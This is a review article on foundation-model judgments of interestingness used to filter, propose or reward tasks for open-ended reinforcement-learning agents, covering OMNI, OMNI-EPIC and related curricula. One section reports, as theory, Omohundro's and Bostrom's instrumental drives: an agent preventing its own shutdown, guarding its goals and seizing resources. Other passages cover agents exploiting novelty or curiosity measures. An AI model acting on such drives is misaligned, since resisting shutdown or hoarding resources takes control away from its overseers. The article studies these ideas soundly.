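# Foundation-model judgments of interestingness as intrinsic reward for open-ended agents

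## Open-ended learning, intrinsic reward and the problem of defining "interesting"

Open-ended learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to build agents that keep learning new skills for as long as they run, with no fixed final task. Such an agent needs a way to choose what to learn next. Since about 2023, several research groups have used a foundation model to make part of that choice. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad human-made data, such as a language model or a vision-language model (which takes in images as well as text). It judges whether tasks or situations are interesting or dull, and its judgments guide the training of the agent, which is usually much smaller.

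That other agent mostly learns by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and sometimes collects a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. In many open-ended systems the agent also receives a description of its current task, such as "collect wood", and earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds. The curriculum is the rule that decides which task the agent trains on next.

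Rewards for finished tasks can be very rare, and an agent that never stumbles on a success has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes for itself:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

Here β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Some systems drop the task reward altogether and run on the intrinsic part alone.

Even simple environments can offer so many tasks that an agent has to choose among them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid world called BabyAI, in which a task is a sequence of instructions of four kinds: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one thing next to another. Sequences of up to five instructions give 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks, even when tasks that differ only in the object count as the same one. A sixth instruction would add 4,096 more.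 *OMNI* also uses a simulated kitchen with no limit on sequence length, so the number of tasks is infinite. Drawing tasks at random wastes most of the practice, because most of them are far too hard for a beginner. Drawing random words is worse, because it produces nonsense such as "fish chicken pick up rainbow", an example given in *OMNI*. Writing the curriculum by hand is impractical, since it requires knowing how hard every task is for the agent at every stage of its training.

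### Why hand-written measures of interest fail

Researchers have tried for decades to reduce interest to a formula. One old idea is to reward surprise. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its intrinsic reward is the size of its prediction error. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) cites examples of such curiosity methods going back to 1991. In a familiar room, the predictions are good and the reward shrinks, so the agent moves on. But if the room contains a source of pure noise, such as a screen of static, more experience won't improve the predictions. The reward continues, and an agent that maximises it has an incentive to keep watching the screen.

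Noise causes similar problems for curricula that use regret, the gap between the agent's best return so far on a task and its average return. A large gap is meant to indicate that the agent still has something to learn, but in a highly random environment it may only mean that the agent was lucky once. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found regret can favour random tasks over learnable ones for this reason.

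Novelty measures reward an agent according to how much its latest behavior differs from its earlier behavior. Someone has to define "difference", though, and the easiest way to be different is usually trivial. An agent can produce any number of solutions that count as new under the chosen measure but are worthless. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later co-wrote OMNI, described this problem in 2011.

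Learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task, works better. The success rate stays near zero on a task that is far too hard, stays near one on a mastered task, and fluctuates around a constant on a task of pure luck. None of these tasks shows lasting progress, so the curriculum mostly skips them and focuses on tasks the agent is currently getting better (or worse) at. Its weakness is that an open-ended environment offers endless things to get better at. OMNI gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. The agent's success rate rises as it learns each one, so learning progress alone can't distinguish yet another arrangement from a new skill such as cooking.

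Zhang and colleagues describe these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, which they quote in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law fits the novelty-seeking agent, which exploits its measure, better than it fits the silverware agent. Learning progress tracks learning quite accurately, so the silverware agent isn't exploiting its measure. It fails because learning was only part of what the designers wanted.

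OMNI proposes using a foundation model's judgment of what is interesting instead of a hand-written formula. People often write about what they find interesting or boring. The paper argues that a foundation model trained on that text has already learned the pattern, so a suitable prompt can retrieve it without anyone having to define "interesting". OMNI calls a foundation model used this way a model of interestingness. It defines "interesting" only roughly, as worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel, and otherwise appeals to Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it".

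Even if a model has perfectly absorbed what humans find interesting, human interest might not be a good guide for an agent in a grid world. The argument that it is rests mostly on analogy. Children at play pick up skills they later need, and scientists who explore with no use in mind sometimes find one. These analogies are reasonable, but both concern learners with human bodies and human futures. The model's judgments also depend on its prompt. OMNI's prompts give the aim as learning as many "interestingly different" skills or tasks as possible, and one version adds worked examples of choosing interesting tasks. Some of the model's notion of interest therefore comes from the people who wrote the prompt.

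Goodhart's law also applies to a language model's judgment once training optimises for it. Cloos and colleagues make the related objection that, across this whole tradition, an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress, even if agents produce diverse behaviour without a final task. They note that recent systems that ask language models for training problems still filter or optimise those problems by explicit criteria, including interestingness. A language model's judgment is presumably a richer target than a count of new states, and so harder to satisfy with worthless behaviour. How much harder has to be tested, and it depends a good deal on how training uses the judgment.

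### Where a verdict can act

In the simplest arrangement, the foundation model filters a list of tasks that the designers already have. It labels some tasks as boring, and the curriculum samples those far less often. The main version of OMNI works this way, adding the filter to a curriculum based on learning progress.

The model that judges which tasks are interesting can also propose tasks that aren't on a predefined list, based on which tasks the agent does well and which it has failed. In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote the code conditions for checking whether the agent had completed each one.

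Alternatively, the agent can be rewarded for reaching a state or causing an event that the judge rates highly, whatever its task, and even if it has none. Motif, for example, trains a reward function on a language model's preferences between captions, short texts that describe what has just happened in a game.

Only payment is intrinsic reward in the strict sense. When OMNI's judge filters or proposes, the agent's reward still comes from completing the task in hand, and it earns no bonus for the task being interesting. The case for treating all three together is that they do much the same work on the agent. Suppose that at some point in training the curriculum draws task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the agent's expected reward on it is *J*ᵢ. Training then pushes up the sum

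*p*₁*J*₁ + *p*₂*J*₂ + *p*₃*J*₃ + …

Cutting a task's probability *p*ᵢ to a thousandth of its value shrinks that task's term as much as cutting its reward to a thousandth would. A task the judge never proposes has a probability of zero, which has the same effect as zero reward. In each case, the judge's judgment determines which behaviour training reinforces.

The equivalence has limits. Filtering out a task frees practice time for others, whereas cutting its reward leaves the agent practising it for little or no reward. More important, a model that filters or proposes tasks judges each whole task before the agent acts, so the agent cannot improve the judgment by behaving oddly in the middle of an episode. At worst, it can complete the task as literally specified and miss the point. When the judgment is itself the reward, the model (or a reward function trained on its judgments) evaluates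 the results of the agent's own behaviour, and training will search for whatever scores well, including states that the judge rates wrongly. This use of the judgments is therefore the most exposed to Goodhart's law, but it can also guide the agent through the long stretches in which it completes no task.

Some recent work does without the second agent. Cloos and colleagues gave an AI coding assistant a simulated body on an island with some blocks, a rock and a ring, and left thirteen copies there for thirty hours each with no task and no reward. The copies climbed hills, built towers and ran small experiments on the island's physics. There was no reinforcement learning during the run and only the agents' written notes changed, so whatever sense of interest the foundation model has acted directly. The main runs also included a file that described the agent as curious and easily bored, so the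 signal did not come entirely from the model.

### Instrumental drives as a yardstick

A foundation model's judgments of interestingness make some skills common in the trained agent and leave others rare. A natural comparison for this pattern is the theory of instrumental drives, which are tendencies to seek things that are useful for many different final goals. An open-ended learner has no final goal to work backwards from, so skills that serve nearly any goal seem likely to be useful to it. These drives also worry safety researchers. If the model's judgments closely favored skills that serve these drives, that would bode well for the agent's competence, but it might also make the agent harder to control.

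Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on that paper, explains the reasoning with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so by its own standard it should prevent that. A better learning algorithm or more computing hardware would help it in every future game, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others to get the hardware. If someone rewrote its goal, its future self would work for something else, so it should protect the goal too.

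In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that attaining certain intermediate aims raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those aims. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. His example is filing a tax return, which nobody has a drive to do, though it is useful for almost any goal a person has. But the word is short and remains in use, and it need not imply any feeling.

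Bostrom and Omohundro agree on four items, but their support for better tools and information is more uneven. Bostrom lists tools under a separate heading, "technological perfection", meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs. Omohundro's 2008 paper includes only a drive to use resources efficiently, although in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) he had listed a creativity drive that leads to new algorithms, devices and processes. Neither author lists information separately. Bostrom mentions it under cognitive enhancement. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro derives exploration from the search for resources and adds that systems will want information, which they might get through trade, spying or better sensors.

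| Drive | Why it serves most goals | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that has ceased to exist can do nothing more for its goal | Omohundro; Bostrom |
| Preserving one's goals | A future self with other goals will pursue those instead | Omohundro; Bostrom |
| Improving one's abilities | Better reasoning and learning pay off in later decisions | Omohundro; Bostrom |
| Better tools | The same inputs yield more | Bostrom; in part Omohundro, as "creativity" |
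| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power have a use in almost any plan | Omohundro; Bostrom |
| Information-seeking | Knowing more improves choices | Bostrom, under improving abilities; Omohundro, under resources |

Most of these arguments are informal, and they concern idealised agents. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) provides a mathematical model for the resources row. Its agent acts in a world of separate regions, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can take. Extra resources can only add options, so they never hurt, and they help whenever the best plan includes a step that needs them. The agent therefore takes them unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares limit the result to cases where such a simple model applies.

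Waser objected in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also convergent aims, so intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. In the formal model, agents trade only while trade yields more than taking by force. Whether or not trade and cooperation lead to ethical behaviour, Waser's point shows that the six rows are not exhaustive. Bostrom also qualifies the claim of convergence, noting that software that can copy itself freely may place little value on any one copy, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own.

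Systems that borrow human interest also differ from the theory in that their reward can make an agent pursue for its own sake something the theory treats as a means, such as information. In the formal models that Bostrom cites, the value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Suppose a prize worth 10 lies in one of two boxes. A guess is worth 5 on average and a look inside guarantees 10, so the look is worth 5. The colour of the boxes is worth nothing if it has no connection with the prize, and an agent that seeks information instrumentally will ignore it. An agent that earns intrinsic reward for whatever a judge finds interesting will go and look at the colour if the judge rates colours as interesting. Similarly, if the judge's approval earns the agent reward for gathering wood and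 tools or staying alive, it will keep doing so whether or not this helps with any later task.

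## Filtering a list of tasks by interest

OMNI filters its list of tasks by checking whether the agent can currently get better at each one and whether that improvement would be worthwhile. It uses the agent's recent successes and failures for the first check and the judge for the second. It multiplies the two results to give each task a weight, and the curriculum draws tasks in proportion to their weights. Training on these tasks changes the agent's success rates, and OMNI then recalculates the weights.

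### From success rates to learning progress

The first half of the calculation comes, with small changes, from an earlier OpenAI project, *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent in the building game Minecraft to fetch any of 107 items on command, from dirt to diamonds. Many items require others first, so practice at fetching a diamond is wasted on an agent that can't yet make the tools to mine one.

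Kanitscheider and colleagues track how an agent's success rate on a task changes instead of how high it is. A middling rate can mean that a task is neither too easy nor too hard, but it can also reflect where the agent starts. For example, an agent can only collect jungle planks if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in a fifth of its attempts, its success rate can't rise above 20%, even once it has learned the task perfectly. A curriculum that picks tasks with middling rates would keep assigning this one after the agent had learned it.

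Measuring a change is harder than it sounds, because success rates come from a limited number of attempts and jump around by luck. One could take two readings a time Δ*t* apart and divide the difference by Δ*t*. Kanitscheider and colleagues show that the expected squared error of this estimate is roughly

2σ² / (*n*Δ*t*²) + *c*²Δ*t*² / 4

where *n* is the number of attempts behind each reading, σ² is the variance of a single attempt and *c* is how sharply the true success curve bends. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the readings move apart. The second is the error from missing recent bends, which grows. The best gap is (8σ² / *nc*²)^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many attempts.

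In practice they use running averages, which draw on the whole history instead of two readings. OMNI does the same, but first normalises each measured success rate against that of a policy that picks actions at random, so that a task the agent completes by luck doesn't look like a skill. It then computes a fast average of the normalised rate, in which recent readings count most, and a slow average, which applies the same smoothing to the fast one. When the agent improves, the fast average rises before the slow one, and the gap between them is the raw signal of progress.

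Suppose the normalised success rate on a task jumps from 0 to 0.2 and stays there. The gap between the fast and slow averages is widest after one averaging period (1,250 optimisation steps in the Minecraft runs), when the fast average has reached about 0.126 and the slow one about 0.053. After five periods the gap has shrunk to less than a tenth of its peak, and the curriculum stops prioritising the task even though the agent still fails it four times in five. This is the right outcome for jungle planks, but less obviously right for a task on which the agent is stuck.

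Before taking the difference, OMNI passes both averages through a reweighting function that it shares with the Minecraft curriculum:

*f*(*p*) = (1 − *q*)*p* / (*p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*)), with *q* = 0.1

learning progress = | *f*(fast average) − *f*(slow average) |

The function runs from 0 to 1, as *p* does, but it climbs steeply at first and then flattens. A rise in success from 0.1 to 0.2 takes *f* from 0.50 to 0.69, which scores about 0.19. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 only takes *f* from 0.973 to 0.988, which scores about 0.015. The same ten-point improvement counts thirteen times as much at the low success rate as at the high one.

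Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many tasks passably, and they cared little about raising its success rate on a known task from 95% to near-perfect. Tasks with low success rates also yield few successes to learn from, so they need more practice. The reweighting also partly makes up for the lag that smoothing introduces, because success is lowest just as the agent starts to learn. A task that shows no change still scores zero whatever its success rate, so the extra weight on low success rates doesn't bring back impossible tasks.

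The vertical bars in the formula mean that a fall in success counts as much as a rise. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried a version that counted only rises, and its agents went through cycles of forgetting. An agent that got better at finding saplings would practise more on the surface, improve at other surface items and be given even more surface tasks, while its mining skills decayed. A curriculum that also responds to decline assigns mining tasks again before the agent loses the skill.

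Finally, the Minecraft curriculum standardises the scores across tasks and passes them through an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at the 90% quantile of a normal distribution. Most of the practice then goes to the tasks with the most progress, but the curve levels off at the top so that one or two tasks don't get all of it.

With uniform sampling, the Minecraft agent learned 17 of the 107 items, counting an item as learned if the success rate was above 5%. A bonus for picking up items other than the one requested raised this to 43, and limiting the bonus to items the agent hadn't yet learned raised it to about 70. The learning-progress curriculum brought it to 82. Most of the improvement came from the bonuses. Each figure is from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs. Kanitscheider and colleagues describe the project as partial work.

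### How the judge splits the list

OMNI sorts tasks into an interesting set and a boring set by comparing them, rather than having the judge score each one on an absolute scale. It first puts the task with the highest success rate in the interesting set. It then asks the judge which of the other tasks are boring for an agent that already does this one well, and puts those in the boring set. It repeats these steps with the remaining tasks until all are sorted.

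Starting from the highest success rate ensures that the filter keeps the easier of two near-duplicate tasks. For example, collecting one piece of coal and collecting eight are near-duplicates, so the filter should drop one. An agent that can collect eight can also collect one, so collecting one will normally have the higher success rate. It enters the interesting set first, and the judge can then reject collecting eight as a variation on it. Starting from the lowest success rate would keep the harder task and discard the one the agent has to learn first.

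In both Crafter and BabyAI, the judge receives only text, consisting of a statement of the aim, the names of tasks, and examples in which Zhang and colleagues had already labelled tasks as interesting or boring. This technique, called few-shot prompting, relies on a language model's tendency to continue a pattern in its prompt. In Crafter the judge was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and the code that Zhang and colleagues released includes a stored copy of its predictions. A stored copy is enough because the judgments depend on the wording of the tasks and on which ones the agent does well, not on what happens on the screen.

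A "boring" verdict multiplies a task's weight by 0.001. If a list has 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with the same current learning progress, then without the judge each task gets 1/105 of the practice, or about 0.95%, and the interesting ones together get 14%. With the judge, the total weight falls from 105 to 15 + 90 × 0.001 = 15.09. Each interesting task then gets 6.6% of the practice, and together they get 99.4%, while each boring task comes up about once in 15,000 draws.

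Practice on the interesting tasks has gone up sevenfold, the most any filter could achieve here because those tasks make up a seventh of the list. A filter's benefit therefore depends heavily on what share of the list is uninteresting.

Because the judge's factor multiplies learning progress, a task needs both to be drawn often. If the judge rates a task as very interesting but the agent can't begin to do it, the task has no learning progress, so the curriculum rarely draws it. The judge therefore doesn't have to assess feasibility, which it would have little basis for assessing because its only information about the agent is the agent's successes.

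### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Zhang and colleagues defined 15 tasks in it that they considered interesting, such as collecting a piece of coal, and 90 boring ones that required the same things in larger numbers. They added 1,023 impossible tasks to represent the parts of an open-ended world that a learner cannot master, and turned off the game's survival demands for the main runs. In both Crafter and BabyAI, the grid world of instruction sequences described earlier, they trained agents with each method using ten random seeds.

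| Environment | Tasks on the list | Learned with uniform sampling | Learned with learning progress | Learned with OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 1,128, of which 105 possible | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

In Crafter, most of the improvement over uniform sampling comes from learning progress, not from judging interest. Uniform sampling spends 91% of its practice on impossible tasks, and learning progress alone prevents this. Adding the judge further raises the result from 55 to 82.

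Only 15 of the tasks are interesting, so at least 67 of the 82 that OMNI's agents learned were tasks that the designers had called boring and the curriculum had almost stopped practising. The most likely explanation is transfer. An agent that can find and mine coal needs little extra training to do it several times, but gathering wood repeatedly won't teach it to work iron. The agent can spend the time saved on repeats learning to reach new materials, and each new material makes its own repeats easier to learn. If that's right, the filter works because agents can pick up the boring tasks by learning related interesting ones, which makes practising the boring ones separately redundant. The result is weaker evidence on whether the interesting tasks had any value beyond making the boring ones easier to learn.

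In BabyAI, OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but only from 4 to 8 out of 1,364, which is well under 1% of the list. The improvement still suggests that the filter's benefit doesn't depend entirely on how the Crafter list was built, because the BabyAI list came from combining instructions and wasn't padded with 90 obvious duplicates for a filter to remove.

Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) reimplemented OMNI and the learning-progress curriculum in *Syllabus*, a software library of curriculum methods. Their versions matched the success rates of the originals in Crafter throughout training. Because they used the original training program and the same kinds of task, this was more a check on the curriculum code than a fresh replication.

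### How much came from pretraining?

To test whether GPT-3 could usefully judge which tasks are interesting, Zhang and colleagues compared its judgments with those of a hand-made oracle that applies the designers' own definition of boring. Agents trained with GPT-3's judgments did almost as well as agents trained with the oracle's.

Near-parity shows that GPT-3 could recover the definition the designers had in mind, but not where GPT-3 got it. The designers decided that repeats were boring, built a list in which repeats were the main kind of boring task, and put labelled examples in the prompt. A model could do well on that list by detecting that "collect 8 coal" is "collect coal" with a number added, without modelling what people find interesting.

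An additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this deflationary reading, at least for the basic list. They replaced the language model with sentence embeddings, which turn each task description into a series of numbers so that similar sentences get similar numbers. This method can only measure how alike two descriptions are, yet it matched OMNI on repeats. Embedding models also learn from human text, so the result doesn't make pretraining irrelevant, but filtering the Crafter list required only judging similarity, which is much less demanding than deciding what is interesting.

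Zhang and colleagues' best reply is a variant that makes boring tasks harder to spot by adding compound tasks, which join simpler tasks together. Here the embedding judge fell behind the language model. That makes sense, since a compound task resembles its parts in wording whether or not doing them together takes any new skill. The language model must have been using more than overlap between descriptions, and pretraining is the natural source. This comparison is the paper's most persuasive evidence that the language model contributes knowledge of its own.

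The synonym variant added tasks that ask for the same thing in different words, as "gather" might replace "collect". Recognising these duplicates takes knowledge of English, which the designers didn't have to supply. But agents trained with the judge at first fell short of those trained with the oracle, and the gap closed only after Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt. They could see the problem because they had an oracle to compare against. A system meant to run without a known list of boring tasks has no such reference, so if its prompt missed some class of duplicates, the agent would waste practice on them without anyone noticing.

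So the judge used its knowledge of language, but the decision about which differences count came largely from people. The examples may have done little more than show the format of the answer, though, and GPT-3 might have called repeats boring without them. Removing the examples would help to separate the two explanations. Reversing their labels would be a harsher test, because a judge with a firm sense of interest should keep to its own judgments instead of following the new labels as a pattern-matcher would. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants a better curriculum, since a handful of examples is an easy way to specify what one wants. It matters more for the claim that pretraining has already captured human interest. Fine-tuning the judge on human feedback would make its standard depend even more on the people giving the feedback and less on pretraining.

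### Other ways to rank the same tasks

The comparison between OMNI and learning progress also depends on how strong a baseline learning progress is, and Sullivan and colleagues found a simple rule that beats it in Crafter. The rule, sampling for learnability, favours tasks with a high *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. This score is 0 for tasks that always fail or always succeed, and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Kanitscheider and colleagues rejected the idea of favouring tasks with middling success rates, and their objection still applies, because a task like jungle planks, where the success rate can't exceed 20%, would keep a score of 0.16 forever. Crafter apparently has too few such tasks for this to hurt performance.

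Sullivan and colleagues then added OMNI's filter to the learnability rule, and report that the combination didn't work well. This casts some doubt on the idea that interest is a separate ingredient that can improve any curriculum. If the judge removes tasks that aren't worth learning, that should help whatever rule ranks the rest. The failure may be specific to their set-up, and a single negative result in one environment is limited evidence. Still, it suggests that the judge helped in Crafter partly by correcting for weaknesses of learning progress.

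A more basic restriction is that the judge needs tasks described in text. Sullivan and colleagues tested curricula in three other environments: Procgen, a set of small video games; the dungeon game NetHack; and Neural MMO, a simulation with many agents. The tasks in those tests were mostly random seeds and maps, which determine the layout the agent faces. They left OMNI out of all three tests because a language model can't judge how interesting a level is from its number. The curricula they did test mostly performed poorly outside the environments where researchers had first tried them, and learning progress gave no lasting advantage over random sampling in any of the three. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that Crafter, where OMNI got its most impressive results, favors curriculum methods because mastering one of its tasks tends to make the next one learnable immediately.

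Even in a game like Crafter, there may be better questions to ask a language model than whether a task is interesting. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show that training on the task with the most expected progress is optimal if three conditions hold: all tasks matter equally, practice on one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice now doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions almost never hold in real training, because a single network learns all the tasks.

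In these terms, OMNI's judge relaxes the first condition by giving each task an importance of 1 or 0.001. Pappalardo and colleagues object that methods of this kind pick out individually valuable tasks without modelling how training on one affects learning on the rest. That describes OMNI's method fairly but is a little harsh on the question its judge is given, because calling eight pieces of coal boring *because the agent can already collect one* comes close to saying that practice on the smaller task has covered the larger. The main gap is that OMNI can mark a task down for adding nothing new but can't mark one up for preparing the agent to learn ten others. It may also mark down a task the agent needs to practise, such as collecting eight pieces of coal when a later recipe requires them all at once.

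Their alternative has a language model draw a graph of the tasks before training starts. Each arrow from one task to another is weighted from 0 to 1 by how strongly learning the first should help with the second, either directly or by making later practice more productive. A task's downstream potential is a sum over the unsolved tasks it leads to. Each of these adds its importance times the product of the weights along the strongest path to it, discounted for every step. Suppose gathering wood helps with making a pickaxe at 0.9, and the pickaxe helps with mining iron at 0.8. With a discount of 0.9 per step and an importance of 1 for each task, the downstream potential of gathering wood is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the pickaxe plus 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.58 from the iron, or 1.39 in total. Once the agent can make the pickaxe reliably, the 0.81 is dropped from the sum. The curriculum then puts each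 task's own importance and downstream potential on a common scale, combines them, and multiplies the result by learning progress.

Learning progress also can't rank tasks that the agent has never completed, because they all score zero. For each of these, the language model lists other tasks that the agent should normally be able to do before direct practice is likely to help. The curriculum can then distinguish a task that is almost within the agent's reach from one that is still far too hard.

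Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 goals described in words in Craftax, a larger game in the style of Crafter. The method did best when the aim was to learn one target task, and it made substantial progress on targets where learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. Across all the goals, the benefit was modest for an agent limited to basic actions. It was larger, and lasted to the end of training, for an agent that could reuse behaviours it had already learned.

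## Inventing new tasks and writing their environments

A filter can only choose among tasks that someone has already written down. Without a list of tasks, a system has to invent the task, provide an environment where the agent can attempt it, and find a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. OMNI's filter didn't have to judge whether a task was feasible, because OMNI could estimate that from the agent's success rates. A new task has no success rates yet, so a model that invents tasks has to guess whether the agent can learn them.

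### OMNI in a kitchen

Zhang and colleagues tried this in one kitchen of AI2-THOR, a nearly photorealistic simulator of household rooms. The agent receives a camera image and a description of its task, and it has 13 actions, such as moving ahead, picking something up and slicing. The simulator selects the object for each action based on the task and what is in view. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and a penalty of 0.001 for every step.

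GPT-4 receives a list of tasks the agent does well (with a success rate above 0.6) and a list of tasks it has tried but can't yet do. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but it couldn't find the bread or a plate, pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4's written reasoning favoured simple interactions with familiar objects as the next step, and it proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. These proposals join a growing list of tasks, and the learning-progress curriculum sets how often the agent practises each one.

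GPT-4 also writes a success check for each task, as a sequence of states that the simulator can test. For picking up the knife, the knife must be visible and then in the agent's grip. For slicing the potato with the knife, the potato must be visible, then the knife, and then the potato must be sliced. The potato check doesn't test whether the agent is holding the knife, so the agent could pass without using it unless the simulator requires a knife for slicing.

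The two baselines used random tasks. A program strung together up to ten random states and discarded impossible ones, such as picking up the fridge, and GPT-4 translated the rest into English. One baseline sampled these tasks uniformly. The other added them to a growing list at the same rate as OMNI added GPT-4's proposals, and applied the learning-progress curriculum. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the median number of tasks learned was 0 with uniform sampling (95% interval 0–2), 2 with learning progress (0–3) and 13 with OMNI (11–17).

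Nobody can test an agent on infinitely many tasks, so Zhang and colleagues scored each method only on tasks it had sampled itself. Each agent therefore faced a different test, and OMNI's was probably the easiest, since finding a coffee machine is far simpler than reaching ten arbitrary kitchen states in order. Translation errors may also have lowered the baselines' scores. In one of three sample translations, a state with a knife in a pot became an instruction to put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. The agent reads the English, but the simulator checks success against the code, so an agent that followed this instruction would have failed.

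The result shows that GPT-4 could propose tasks a beginner can learn, which random generation mostly could not. It is much weaker evidence that asking for interesting tasks helped, because the experiment had no version in which GPT-4 was asked only for learnable ones.

### OMNI-EPIC's loop

In the kitchen, GPT-4 could set new goals but couldn't change the room. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had foundation models write the environment as well, in Python code for a physics simulator called PyBullet. Their system repeats this loop:

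1. The task archive stores every task the agent has attempted, with its description, its code and a note of whether the agent learned it. Three task descriptions start it off.
2. The system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the most similar ones, five learned and five failed. It measures similarity with text embeddings.
3. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reads these examples and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting. The prompt explains "interesting" as novel, useful according to humans, or creative or surprising.
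4. Claude 3 Opus turns the description into code that sets up the scene, moves the objects, computes the reward, ends the episode and tests for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. After that the system drops the task.
5. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the system discards it.
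6. An agent trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the policy for the most similar task already learned.
7. The success test in the code decides whether the agent has learned the task. If it hasn't, the environment generator revises the task, perhaps with a different reward or a simpler world, and the agent tries again. The number of revisions is limited.
8. The task goes into the archive as learned or failed, and the loop starts again.

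In step 2, Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks rather than varied ones because they want new tasks to build on old ones. But the model proposing a task sees only a small part of the archive and may repeat a task stored elsewhere. Step 5 guards against this by searching for the new task's own nearest neighbours.

The fourth task in one of their runs illustrates the loop. The agent was a simulated R2D2, the wheeled robot from *Star Wars*, with six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. It had already learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another bridge whose segments rose and fell. Claude 3 Opus combined the two in a new task. Its code placed two platforms 25 metres apart and joined them with six moving segments, each three metres long, with one-metre gaps between them. The robot gained a point for every time step it stayed on the bridge or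 platforms, plus a reward for its speed towards the far side, and the episode ended if it fell. Training started from the policy learned on the earlier moving bridge, and the robot learned to cross.

The code doesn't quite match its description, though. According to the description, the robot must reach the end platform, which is three metres wide. The success test requires it to come within 0.25 metres of the platform's centre, because the code uses half the platform's thickness where half its width would make sense. The last moving segment also overlaps the end platform by a metre. The robot learned the task anyway, but the loop has no check for mistakes like these if the code runs.

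Failures also shaped the tasks that followed. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks involved crossing platforms without pushing anything. When it failed on a terrain with obstacles, the next version had the same objective but fewer obstacles.

### What OMNI-EPIC's runs found

Training takes about an hour per task on two GPUs, so Faldor and colleagues also ran the loop for 200 iterations without training and assumed that the agent succeeded at every task. The starting tasks had no moving objects, but the run produced football with a moving goalkeeper, deliveries by conveyor belt, a dodgeball arena and table service in a busy restaurant.

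Some of these tasks are beyond the robot. R2D2 can't grip anything, yet the restaurant task has it stack dishes, and a building-site task has it pick up bricks, metal and planks and put them in the right bins. The building-site code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it and as placed when it touches its bin, so the robot might succeed by pushing, which isn't the task described. A run that treats every task as solved records all such tasks as learned and builds on them. Such a run shows how varied the models' ideas are, but not whether they make a workable curriculum.

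To measure that range, Faldor and colleagues embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, laid a 50-by-50 grid over the result and counted the occupied squares. They compared the full system with one that had no task archive, and with one that neither asked for interesting tasks nor used the second verdict. The full system filled significantly more squares than either, but they ran each version only three times. Even if the full system were only as good as another version, all three of its runs would beat all three of the other's by chance one time in twenty. In the shorter runs with training, the full system again did better, but the differences weren't always significant.

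The measure also counts any difference in wording or code, whether or not it matters. A prompt that asks for novel and surprising tasks should produce more varied text, and apparently it does, but this does not show whether the added variety is worth learning.

There were five shorter runs with training. In the one that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting. They then changed one part of the loop at a time:

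| Version of the loop | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 16 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive, not by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

The results show a single run for each version, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The most informative result comes from the version in which the robot learned none of the tasks. Claude 3 Opus still aimed for interesting tasks, but the prompt no longer asked for ones suited to the robot's current skills. The altered prompt also called for rich environments with many objects and terrains, which may have made the tasks harder still. Even so, a model's judgments of interestingness seem to be of little use to an agent with few skills unless something else keeps the tasks within its reach.

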